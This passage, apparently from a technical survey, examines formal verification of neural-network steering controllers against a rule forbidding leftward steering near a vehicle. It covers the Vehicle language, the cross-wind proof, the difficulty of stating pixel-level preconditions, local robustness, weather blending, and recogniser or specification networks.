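Because this is an input-output property, a verifier can check it without analysing the vehicle's motion again. If the check succeeds, the envelope allows everything the network does, so the safety proof applies to the network too. In the 5-metre rule, an engineer chose the distance because it sounded sensible, whereas VerSAILLE derives the property from a proof that obeying it prevents collisions.

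The derived property is often harder to check because braking distances contain the square of the speed, and most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, which splits the problem into linear problems that ordinary verifiers can solve. It approximates the curved boundaries and uses exact calculation where the approximation leaves a possible counterexample. They applied the two methods to cruise control, steering under uncertainty and ACAS X, where they proved some scenarios safe and listed the counterexample regions in others.

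For sideways movement, the invariant could be that the vehicles keep the RSS safe gap. The network would have to choose a sideways acceleration that preserves this gap until the next decision. The formula for the gap contains the square of the sideways speed, so a verifier limited to linear inequalities could not check it directly. The proof would also depend on the physical assumptions of RSS.

### From metres to network inputs

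A proof can also go wrong when engineers translate the rule for the verifier. They usually rescale a network's inputs, often to between 0 and 1, because networks learn better that way, so they have to convert a rule written in metres into the network's units before the verifier can check it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues designed a language called Vehicle to close what they call the "embedding gap", the lack of a practical way to connect these two versions of the rule.

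Suppose a network receives gaps of 0 to 50 metres as numbers from 0 to 1, and offsets of −4 to 4 metres in the same way. In Vehicle's notation, without the type declarations, the 5-metre rule would look roughly like this:

```
normalise x = [ x ! gap / 50, (x ! offset + 4) / 8 ]

nearLeft x = 0 <= x ! gap <= 5 and -1 <= x ! offset <= 1

safe = forall x . nearLeft x =>
         controller (normalise x) ! steering <= 0
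```

A traffic engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can check the second definition because it is in metres. The Vehicle compiler generates the query for the verifier, which is whether any combination of a first input from 0 to 0.1 and a second input from 0.375 to 0.625 produces a positive steering angle. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle translates it back into metres.

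An engineer could easily make a mistake doing this conversion by hand. If she thought the gap input covered 0 to 100 metres, she would convert 5 metres to 0.05, which the network would treat as 2.5 metres. A rescaled version of the original toy network obeys the rule up to 3 metres, so the verifier would successfully prove the wrong rule. Vehicle does the conversion automatically, but somebody still has to write the correct scale into the specification.

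### A car in a cross-wind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle with a network that keeps a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. The road is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre. In each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per second and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network reads the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The property it must satisfy is:

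|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 → |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The expression 2x − y is a simple forecast of the car's next position. If the car has moved from y to x and keeps moving in the same way, it will be at x + (x − y) after the next step. The network must correct this forecast so that it lies within 1.25 metres of the centre.

A bound of 1.25 is enough to keep the car on the road. The current reading counts twice in the forecast and the previous reading once, so sensor errors can shift the forecast by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres. The change in the wind can add another metre. The true position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. The next sensor reading is at most 3.25, so the precondition holds again, and the same argument covers every later step.

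The compiler converts the readings from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. It produces two questions for a verifier called Marabou, one for each side of the road. With u₁ and u₂ for the rescaled current and previous readings, the question for the left side is whether any permitted inputs give:

16u₁ − 8u₂ + c ≥ 5.25

The number 5.25 has no obvious connection with a road 6 metres wide, which shows why people should not have to write or check such queries themselves.

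Once Marabou has resolved both questions, Vehicle exports the result to Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. The proof that the car stays on the road is written in Agda, and Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* explains how to connect it to the network. Vehicle records a digital fingerprint of the network file, so if someone retrains the network, the old proof no longer passes.

This example is closer to the 5-metre rule than the highway proof is, because it concerns sideways movement. If a neighbouring vehicle stayed in place, an engineer could treat its side as the left edge of the road, but a moving vehicle would need its own position, speed and limits in the model.

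Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, have since repeated the cross-wind proof in three more theorem provers. They point out that Teuber and colleagues' work still required joining the network proof and the vehicle proof by hand, on paper. Vehicle joins the two proofs in software, although the Agda proof depends on Vehicle correctly reporting that the verifier succeeded.

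The Vehicle tool can also turn a specification into a training penalty that grows as the network comes closer to breaking the rule or breaks it more severely. Such a penalty might have helped Cheng and colleagues, whose networks could output fast moves to the left even though the training data contained none. Daggitt and colleagues warn that this training does not guarantee the finished network obeys the rule, so the verifier has to check it afterwards.

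The proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them, sometimes to as few as 4 bits. Daggitt and colleagues say this mismatch has already led verifiers to wrong conclusions, and that the best way to handle it remains an open problem. They describe their car as a toy because a real one would also have to follow a route and avoid obstacles. Their method needs a clear specification of correct behaviour, which they say is hard to provide for computer vision.

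## Why the rule is hard to state over camera pixels

Every proof described so far starts from network inputs that have a meaning on the road, such as the gap g in metres. A network that steers directly from camera images has no such input. If N(x) is the steering angle it outputs for an image x, the 5-metre rule becomes:

for every image x that shows a vehicle within 5 metres on the left, N(x) ≤ 0

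The postcondition is still a formula, but the precondition is now an English phrase. A verifier cannot use the phrase until someone replaces it with constraints on the pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that competing verifiers accept, in which both conditions must consist of constraints joined by "and" and "or".

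*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of such a property with question marks in place of the set of images and the requirement on the output. Both are missing in its example of a car that must detect and avoid every pedestrian, because what counts as avoiding a pedestrian depends on where the pedestrian is. The 5-metre rule is missing only the set of images, since "do not steer left" means the same in every image.

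A greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels is tiny by camera standards, but it consists of 12,544 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 30,000 digits. The rule's precondition has to specify which of these images show a vehicle near on the left.

### Paint, darkness, hidden vehicles and blind spots

An engineer might start with a constraint such as "a large patch in the left half of the image is darker than the road". This detects a black car on pale concrete but not a white one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which, by the manufacturer's account, the camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Adding a constraint for bright patches would also match sunlit walls and snow.

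At night, a car may appear as two bright spots with darkness between them, and street lamps reflected in a wet road can look much the same. If a concrete barrier hides all but a strip of a car's roof, the engineer has to decide how many pixels of the car must be visible for the image to count as showing a vehicle.

Distance is also difficult to express in pixels. A van 2 metres wide and 5.5 metres away spans as many pixels horizontally as a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.95 metres away. The rule applies to the car but not to the van, so a constraint on width in pixels works only if something else identifies the type of vehicle.

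A longer list of constraints might handle each of these cases, but not a vehicle outside the camera's view. A front camera with a 90-degree field of view covers 45 degrees to either side, and a car directly alongside is at about 90 degrees, so the camera can record exactly the same image whether or not that car is there. If the precondition includes this image, the rule forbids steering left even when the road is empty, and if it excludes the image, the rule allows the network to steer into the car. To tell the two situations apart, the network needs another camera or a memory of earlier images in which the car was visible.

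Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, a car parts supplier, write in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that pixels can be combined in practically infinite ways and that detailed specification at that level becomes impossible. They recommend describing the operational design domain in terms of weather, road features and traffic, and using this description to decide what data to collect. Even a complete list of pixel constraints would go out of date, because sensors age and new kinds of road user appear. The paper's example is electric scooter riders, whom a detector trained on older data would generally classify as pedestrians.

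### The circularity argument

The difficulty may be one of principle rather than of effort. The argument has four premises:

1. To prove the rule for an image network, a verifier needs an exact test T(x), which is true if the image x shows a vehicle within 5 metres on the left and false otherwise.
2. T has to be correct for every image the camera could record, including the white truck and the two headlights.
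3. A program that computes T correctly for every such image is a perfect detector of near vehicles on the left.
4. Engineers train networks to recognise vehicles because nobody knows how to write such a detector.

So an engineer can state the precondition only after solving the perception task that the network was supposed to learn. Girard-Satabin and colleagues make this argument about pedestrians, concluding that anyone who could extract their number and location from an image without mistakes would already have solved safe self-driving. That claim is too strong, since a car that knows where everyone is can still skid on ice. But for the 5-metre rule, an exact test would make the proof almost unnecessary, because a programmer could add one line of code that sets any positive steering angle to zero whenever T(x) is true.

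The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. A test that sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses a vehicle would be enough, because a proof for a larger set of images also covers the smaller set inside it. However, false alarms can make the rule too restrictive. If the test is true whenever something solid appears on the left, the rule forbids the network to steer left beside a hedge or a guard rail. If it is true for all images, the rule forbids steering left at all. Except in that last case, nobody can yet write a test that never misses a vehicle.

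Another reply is that a checker can be simpler than the system it checks. The network has to output an angle for every bend and junction, while T outputs only yes or no. Some answers are also far easier to check than to find, such as the prime factors of a large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. The lidar monitor of Chow and colleagues similarly confirms that beams crossed an empty space without recognising a car. A camera pixel records brightness, not distance, so an image contains no equally simple evidence that the space on the left is empty.

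A checker could also be useful if it makes different mistakes from the network, and the less related their errors are, the more it helps. But the network may steer left because the other car is dark and hard to see, and the checker would also have trouble detecting that car.

This reply is a good reason to build checkers, including trained networks, but it does not refute the argument. A proof that uses an imperfect checker covers only the images that the checker picks out, and nobody can prove that these include every image with a vehicle near on the left. The argument does not rule out testing, because people can label a few thousand images by eye and an engineer can run the driving network on each one.

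### Why "all possible images" is the wrong set

An engineer could avoid describing the images by making the property apply to every possible combination of pixel values. For the plain 5-metre rule this would forbid all left turns. A more promising version uses a second output of the network, p(x), its own estimate of the probability that a vehicle is near on the left:

for every image x: p(x) > 0.9 → N(x) ≤ 0

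Both parts of the rule are now formulas, but the property tests only whether the network's steering is consistent with its own recognition of vehicles. A network that never recognises motorcycles can therefore satisfy the property while steering into one.

The verifier's counterexamples are also likely to be useless. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like the static on an untuned television, and a verifier may return one of these as a counterexample. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports checking whether networks that read handwritten digits had confidence above a threshold whenever they chose a particular digit. The counterexamples were often random noise and "arguably of little value". For a related property, *VeriFlow* (2024) also reports counterexamples that did not resemble even badly written digits, although the network classified them with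 high confidence.

These noise images are counterexamples to the property as written, which covers far more inputs than the engineer cares about. An engineer who retrained a steering network to behave well on noise would learn little about how it behaves on roads, and a proof that fails only because of noise is not evidence against the car.

No useful network can satisfy certain properties stated over all possible images. For example, one definition of *global robustness* requires a classifier to give the same answer for any two images that differ by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, 100 steps of at most that size are enough to turn any image into any other. The classifier's answer can't change at any step, so it must be the same for every image. A vehicle detector that satisfies this definition must therefore either always report a vehicle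 or never report one.

### Local robustness

Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness around one recorded image, x₀:

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε → |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ τ

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and τ is the largest acceptable change in the steering angle. The precondition gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit, so it describes a box, as 0 ≤ g ≤ 5 did.

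Local robustness can help with the 5-metre rule. Suppose x₀ shows a car 4 metres to the left and the network steers right by 0.02 radians, so that N(x₀) = −0.02. If a verifier proves local robustness with τ = 0.02, then N(x) ≤ 0 for every image in the box, so the network does not steer left on any of them. A person replaces the test T for x₀ by recognising the car in it, and the proof extends the result to the other images in the box.

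The box around each image is very small. With ε = 0.01, each pixel can change by about 2.5 of an ordinary camera's 255 brightness steps. If the other car moves so that its dark edge shifts by one pixel against a bright road, a pixel may change from 0.7 to 0.2, which is 50 times the allowed change. The box around one video frame may therefore not even contain the next frame. An image of the same car in different paint is much further away.

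A larger ε creates the opposite problem. At ε = 0.5, every box contains the same mid-grey image, because every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. The network would have to treat this image both as a road with a car on the left and as an empty road that bends left.

Local robustness also does not ensure that the steering is correct. A network that outputs 0.1 radians to the left for every image satisfies the formula for every x₀, ε and τ, including τ = 0, because its output never changes. Yet it breaks the 5-metre rule whenever a vehicle is near on the left.

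One remedy is to compare the output with a correct answer instead of with N(x₀). *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes properties of this kind for DAVE-2, a network that steers a vehicle from camera images. If no pixel in an image differed from a test image by more than 2, the steering angle had to lie in a range set by the angle recorded with that test image. The network that always steers left would fail wherever the recorded angle was well to the right. For DroNet, a network that steers a drone, the range extended 10 degrees to either side. That would be far too wide for the 5-metre rule, because a steering angle of 10 degrees turns a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase in a circle of 16 metres radius. The simplest remedy for this rule is to use N(x) ≤ 0 as the postcondition for each image that a person has labelled as showing a near vehicle.

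### A robot on a LEGO road

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) found in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* that even local robustness can be hard to prove for a small camera network. They built a road from LEGO plates and took 385 pictures of it with a small wheeled robot. They marked the centre of the path on each picture, and the robot's software calculates motor commands from that point. There were no other vehicles, so the task was much simpler than obeying the 5-metre rule.

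The team reduced the pictures to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels to keep the network small enough to verify. The network had about 234,000 parameters and output the two coordinates of the path's centre. They tried to prove local robustness for these coordinates.

One version of the network was trained on the pictures alone. The other was also trained with a penalty for violating the robustness property. At each step, a search program looked for a small change to the picture that made the network violate the property, and training reduced that violation. The second network satisfied the property far more often than the first on the examples tested.

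Neither network passed a formal check. The team found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification because it was set up for networks that choose a category, whereas this one outputs coordinates. Of four other verifiers, two could not process the network's structure, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown". A further tool, NNV, did compute limits on the output for a sample picture:

| Largest change per pixel | Training | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
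|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Pictures only | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001 | Pictures and penalty | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

In the last row, the limits allow the predicted point to be anywhere in the picture. Even in the first two rows, the point could be near either side. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step on an ordinary camera.

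Bukhari and colleagues take these results as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But NNV's limits can be wider than the true range of outputs, as interval bounds were for the toy network, so they do not establish that any such change would move the point that far. The training penalty did not make the proof easier, since the limits for the second network were slightly wider. The team also points out that, because nobody can specify the relevant region of images, verifiers usually prove local properties around pictures that engineers already have, and these give no real guarantee for new ones.

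### Larger networks and changes in the weather

Some of the obstacles Bukhari and colleagues met were software limitations that have since become less serious. According to its developers' description in the 2025 competition report, α,β-CROWN handles every layer type in the LEGO network. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on networks that output a steering value. Their property, that the network must steer left for every image in a set of left-turn images, resembles the 5-metre rule in form. They defined the set by the steering command recorded with each image, and used an image generator to fill in the space between recorded images. For the 5-metre rule, the equivalent label would be the distance that lidar measured when the camera took the picture.

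The most recent work addresses the shape of the input set. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a box large enough to contain a night-time version of a daytime image also contains images no camera can form. They replaced the box with a straight line. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they recorded a clear image and a foggy, night-time or low-sun image from exactly the same position, and blended the two:

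x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier now has to cover one unknown number, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. The team applied this method to four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. For positions along a whole route, they computed how far the disturbance could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image, then averaged the results. The average had to stay within about 0.84 degrees. At 20 miles per hour, a steering error of that size would carry the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

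They compared the results with simulated drives. Four of the 16 cases were in clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition and the certificate is vacuous. In the other 12, the verifier's result matched the drives ten times. It matched in all six cases on the motorway-like road, but the team had chosen the 1.85 seconds using drives on that road. The city road is therefore a fairer test, and there the results matched in four of six cases. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify the network. The verifier had allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary independently at each of 133 positions, which did not happen in any single drive.

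For one network on the city road, Ghalan and colleagues found that the average steering deviation was 69 per cent of the limit in full fog but 101 per cent at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at 0.60. Checking only the full-strength images would have certified the network in both conditions, although the car left its lane on every simulated drive. The team attributes these failures to the partial strengths. But the drives took place at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the limit, so something else must have contributed.

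The blends also only approximate real weather. For example, an equal mix of a daytime image and a night-time image with headlights differs from what a camera records at dusk. Another option is to write a formula for the disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog, which produced realistic images but affected the steering much more strongly than the simulator's fog did. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives snow as an example of a disturbance for which a simple formula would be hard to find.

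The line between two images also does not express the 5-metre rule's missing precondition, that a vehicle is near on the left. The property only compares the network's output with its own output in clear weather, so a network that always steers left would satisfy it. Ghalan and colleagues rely on separate drives in clear weather to rule out such a network.

### A requirement for the whole car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose changing the problem. They argue that a formal specification of the learned component may be unnecessary, and that engineers should specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. (They call this "end-to-end" behaviour, which has nothing to do with whether the car uses an end-to-end network.) Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Seshia, Desai and colleagues,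 in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write this in signal temporal logic:

G( car moving → distance to the object > Δ )

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula refers to positions on the road and mentions no image or network.

The 5-metre rule can be stated over physical quantities instead of pixels, as G( d ≤ 5 → u ≤ 0.1 ), where d is the true distance and u is the true sideways speed. Whether the formula holds depends only on these two values, so paint and darkness do not matter, and a car alongside counts even if no camera covers it. The circularity argument does not apply, because a simulator or a well-equipped test track supplies d without recognising anything in an image.

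Proving the formula requires a model of the car's surroundings as well as of the car. For a car that steers by camera, that model has to include whatever affects the image. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic in a city. A model loose enough to include everything that can happen also includes many things that cannot, so the verifier returns too many false alarms to be useful, much as it returned noise when the property covered all possible images. Specifying the whole car therefore solves the problem of stating the rule but leaves most of the difficulty of proving it.

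Properties of single components can still help. Fremont and colleagues recommend *contracts*, which divide a requirement into what a component may assume and what it must then deliver. Ignoring delays, the 5-metre rule could have two:

| Component | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Perception system | The car is within its operational design domain | If a vehicle is within 5 metres on the left, the reported distance is at most 5.5 metres |
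| Controller | The reported distance is at most 5.5 metres | The sideways speed to the left is at most 0.1 metres per second |

The car obeys the rule within its design domain if both components fulfil their contracts and the car carries out its commands accurately. A verifier can try to prove the controller's contract in the same way as for the networks that read distances. It still cannot prove the perception contract, but an engineer can test that contract against distances measured by separate instruments, without defining any set of images.

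The requirement for the whole car also shows which perception errors matter. If the perception system misses a parked car 60 metres away, the ego vehicle does not break the 5-metre rule, but it may if the missed car is 4 metres to the left. In their survey of specifications, Seshia and colleagues describe deriving constraints on a network's inputs from the requirement for the whole system. They stress that these constraints guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification of the network. The 2016 paper suggests that a "likely specification", inferred from examples of a component's behaviour, could be enough for testing that component.

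The survey also proposes a better kind of robustness, *semantic robustness*, which requires similar steering for similar scenes. Similarity depends on the positions and properties of objects instead of on pixels. Two scenes that differ only in the colour of the neighbouring car would count as similar, although their images might differ greatly. This solves the paint problem, but it requires a program that turns descriptions of scenes into images. The network that always steers left would also pass this test.

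Contracts work best when the software has separate parts. A single network that turns images into steering may not report the distance to the other vehicle, and without that distance the rule cannot be split into one part for perception and one for control. An engineer can still specify and test the whole car, and can prove local robustness around chosen images, but cannot verify the controller's part of the rule separately.

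## Using a second network to decide whether a vehicle is near

Nobody can write an exact test for whether a camera image shows a vehicle within 5 metres on the left, but engineers can train a network to approximate one. People label a few thousand images "yes" or "no", and training produces a *recogniser* h that gives one of these answers for any image x. With h in place of the English phrase, the 5-metre rule becomes:

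for every image x: h(x) = yes → N(x) ≤ 0

where N(x) is still the steering angle that the driving network outputs. A verifier can now search for an image on which h outputs "yes" and the driving network steers left. Whether a proof protects anyone on the road depends on how often h is right.

### Attaching the recogniser to a late layer

In their 2019 work on Audi's network, Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The condition that the road bends strongly to the right is as hard to state in terms of pixels as the precondition in the 5-metre rule. The network's size was also a problem, because such a network can have millions of neurons.

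They dealt with both problems by connecting the recogniser to a layer near the network's output instead of to the image. Call the values of the neurons in that layer z. The driving network calculates its output from z alone, so z contains everything about the image that can still affect the steering. The method has four steps:

1. People label recorded images according to whether the precondition holds.
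2. Engineers run the driving network on each image and record z.
3. They train h to work out the label from z, until it makes no mistakes on the training images.
4. A verifier searches for values of z for which h outputs "yes" and the remaining layers produce the forbidden output.

The verifier doesn't have to analyze pixels or the early layers. This is sound because every image produces some z, so if no z breaks the rule, no image does. A counterexample doesn't prove that an image breaks the rule, because there may be no image that produces that z.

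A toy example with two neurons from a late layer shows how the proof works. Let the last layer compute the steering angle δ = 0.1z₁ − 0.2z₂, where z₁ is high when the road bends left and z₂ is high when something is near on the left. Let h output "yes" when z₂ is at least 0.4. If z₁ can be any number, the proof fails, because z₁ = 5 and z₂ = 0.4 give δ = 0.42 radians, which is a left turn.

The verifier therefore needs limits on z. It could calculate them from the range of possible pixel values, but Cheng and colleagues found that this always led to unrealistic counterexamples, such as images without texture. They instead recorded the lowest and highest values that each neuron reached on the training data. If z₁ stayed between 0 and 1, the largest δ for which h outputs "yes" is 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is still too high.

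That result comes from combining the highest z₁ with the lowest z₂ that triggers h, and perhaps no training image did so. Cheng's team often found such limits too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. If z₁ never exceeded z₂ by more than 0.3 in the training data, then

δ ≤ 0.1(z₂ + 0.3) − 0.2z₂ = 0.03 − 0.1z₂

This is at most −0.01 when z₂ is 0.4 or more, so the proof succeeds.

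A new image can still produce values outside the recorded limits, and the proof does not cover that case. The car therefore needs a monitor that compares z with the limits and warns when z falls outside them. The comparison takes very little computing time. Cheng and colleagues recommend such a monitor even without a proof, because an unusual value may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left its operational design domain.

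### The perfect-generalisation assumption and the (1 − γ) guarantee

The proof is about h, so to apply it to the rule about vehicles, Cheng and colleagues first assume *perfect generalisation*. This means that if h is right on every training image, it is right on every possible input. They are in effect assuming that training has produced the perfect detector that, by the circularity argument, nobody knows how to write. No finite set of test images could confirm this assumption.

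They then consider what is left of the guarantee if h makes mistakes. An image falls into one of four groups, each with its own probability:

| | Vehicle near on the left | No vehicle near on the left |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs "yes" | α | β |
| h outputs "no" | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the upper row. The lower right cell needs no proof, because the rule requires nothing when no vehicle is near. False alarms, which have probability β, make the rule stricter but do not weaken the guarantee. The proof does not cover the case where a vehicle is near and h misses it, which has probability γ, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues also require the driving network to behave correctly on any training image that h misses, which engineers can check by running the driving network on those images.

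Here is an example with invented numbers. An engineer picks 10,000 images at random from ordinary driving, has people label them, and compares the labels with h:

| Invented counts | Vehicle near on the left | No vehicle near on the left |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs "yes" | 780 | 300 |
| h outputs "no" | 20 | 8,900 |

If h misses the near vehicle in 20 of 10,000 images, γ is 0.2 per cent and the guarantee is 99.8 per cent. But only 800 of the images show a near vehicle, so h misses 2.5 per cent of those. The guarantee makes h look better at recognising near vehicles than it is, because γ is a share of all the images, including the 9,200 to which the rule does not apply.

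On an emptier road, the figure can become meaningless. If a vehicle is near in only 10 of 10,000 images, a recogniser that always outputs "no" has a γ of 0.1 per cent. Its guarantee of 99.9 per cent is higher than the real recogniser's, even though the proof is vacuous because it covers no images. Engineers who report γ should therefore also report the miss rate among images with a near vehicle.

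The guarantee is also for a single randomly chosen image, not a whole drive. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, and if γ is 0.2 per cent, h would miss 72 of them on average. These misses would probably come in runs, because if h misses a dark car in one image, it is likely to miss it in the next. All 72 could come from about seven seconds beside the same car. But a missed image is not necessarily a violation, since the driving network may still steer correctly.

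Showing that γ is small requires many images. If h makes no misses on 3,000 randomly chosen images, the engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that γ is below 0.1 per cent, but only for roads and weather like those in the sample.

### Results for Audi's network

Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, recorded in different weather and from different lanes. The last layers of Audi's network were simple enough to verify exactly with mixed-integer constraints. Using limits from the training data, the team proved that the network cannot suggest steering far to the left when the road bends right. The proof depends on both the monitor and the recogniser.

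They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason. The 5-metre rule is closer to this unproven property than to the one they proved, because it forbids even slight steering to the left, whereas their proof ruled out only an extreme error.

The most important result for the 5-metre rule is also negative. The recognisers the team trained to detect traffic in adjacent lanes performed almost like random guessing. In the invented sample, a recogniser that guessed at random would miss 400 of the 800 near vehicles. Its γ would be 4 per cent, so the guarantee would still be high, at 96 per cent. But it would also output "yes" for about 4,600 images with no vehicle near, including many left-hand bends, so the proof would almost certainly fail.

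Cheng and colleagues explain the failure with *information bottleneck* theory. A network that reduces a large image to a few numbers discards information, and its late layers keep mainly what is needed for the output. If the traffic in the next lane made little difference to the waypoint and orientation that Audi's network outputs, the network could produce them without keeping information about that traffic in its late layers.

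If this explanation is right and z contains no trace of the neighbouring vehicle, the steering cannot respond to that vehicle, because it depends only on z. The network may still obey the 5-metre rule by always following its lane, but if it ever suggests moving into the left lane, it will do so whether or not a car is there. The recogniser's failure is not conclusive evidence, because a larger recogniser, or one trained on more labelled images, might have found a trace that this one missed.

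The paper suggests looking for a counterexample instead of a proof, either by collecting more data or by making small, deliberate changes to images. A single image with a car near on the left and N(x) > 0 would show that the network violates the rule. A person can confirm that the car is there, so the search needs no recogniser. An engineer who still wants a proof could connect h to an earlier layer, where more information about the traffic may survive, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse. Training the driving network to report near vehicles as a second output would make its late layers more likely to keep that information. The remaining option is a recogniser that takes the image itself as input and shares nothing with the driving network.

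### Specification networks

Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider developed this last option in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They call the second network a *specification network*, because it forms part of the formula. Their example is a driving network f that outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and a specification network g that detects stop signs:

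if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Their specification language, NESAL, names the inputs, runs each network on its input and states what must be true of the outputs. In their notation, the 5-metre rule is:

{ x₁ = x₂ }  y₁ ← N(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← h(x₂)  { y₂ = yes → y₁ ≤ 0 }

The first bracket requires both networks to receive the same image. The software translates both networks into constraints and passes these to a solver, which handles them the same way regardless of which network drives the car. Xie and colleagues could therefore build their tool on Marabou without substantial changes to Marabou's core.

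The experiments used pictures of handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with ten classes of each, and none of the networks controlled steering. Combining three properties, various thresholds and five sets of networks gave 2,200 verification tasks, each limited to half an hour on a laptop-class processor.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises a class, f outputs that class | Counterexamples, one task timed out | Proved for every network |
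| If an image resembles the training data, f is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| The outputs of f and g differ by at most a set amount | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The first property has the same form as the 5-metre rule, so the proofs for traffic signs show that a solver can handle such a formula. But the team had shrunk the signs to 16 × 16 pixels, and the networks for this property were small, with three hidden layers of 12 neurons each in f and 5 each in g. The team believes the low resolution explains why the networks satisfied the property. An engineer would also have to check that such a proof is not vacuous, by testing whether g recognises the signs.

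For the second property, the specification network was an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. With the autoencoder in the formula, the counterexamples looked much more like digits and less like static. An engineer could add the same condition to the 5-metre rule, so that it applies only when h outputs "yes" and the autoencoder reconstructs the image well. The proof would then depend on the autoencoder too, because it would not cover any real road scene that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

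Xie and colleagues suggest three sources of specification networks. Engineers can train their own, researchers and companies can share them in public repositories, and regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV can supply them as a reference standard.

The proof gets easier when h outputs "yes" for fewer images, so a carmaker that chooses its own h gains from choosing a poor one. An official h from a regulator would remove that incentive and let the public compare manufacturers. But cars have different cameras in different positions, so one network might not work equally well for all of them. Manufacturers could train their driving networks until they passed with the official h, without making them any safer around the vehicles it misses. The regulator would also have to update h for new kinds of vehicle, and each update would invalidate the existing proofs.

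### Writing the precondition as a caption

A *vision-language model* could save engineers from training a recogniser for every rule. OpenAI trained CLIP, a well-known example, on a large collection of captioned images. It turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and the two lists are similar when the caption fits the image. An engineer could write the caption "a car close beside us on the left" and use CLIP to measure how well it fits each camera image.

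The simplest way to use such a model would be to put it in the formula as h, but most are far too large to verify. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than any modern *foundation model* (a large general-purpose model). The paper separates a small module that a verifier can handle from the large model behind it.

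Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use a similar division in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They examined a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. They fitted a linear map from its late-layer values to CLIP's numbers for the same images, to compare the network's features with captions. One property they checked was that if the network outputs "truck", its features must fit "wheels" better than "ears". The verifier only had to analyze the map and the network's last layer, and each check took seconds at most.

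Like Cheng's team, Mangal and colleagues set the limits of their ranges using the values that the network produced on real images. The solver found many violations over wide ranges and fewer over narrower ones. Some of the narrowest ranges satisfied every property, but only because each contained a single valid input. The team compares its results to proofs of local robustness and attributes many of the violations to noise within the ranges. It also states that a proof is sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the words.

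The 5-metre rule would be harder to express this way. The study's 18 concepts were visible attributes such as wheels, wings and ears, not positions or distances from the camera. Mangal and colleagues advise against attempting proofs with concepts that the vision-language model represents poorly. An engineer would therefore first have to test whether CLIP can distinguish a car 4 metres away on the left from one 8 metres away, or from one on the right.

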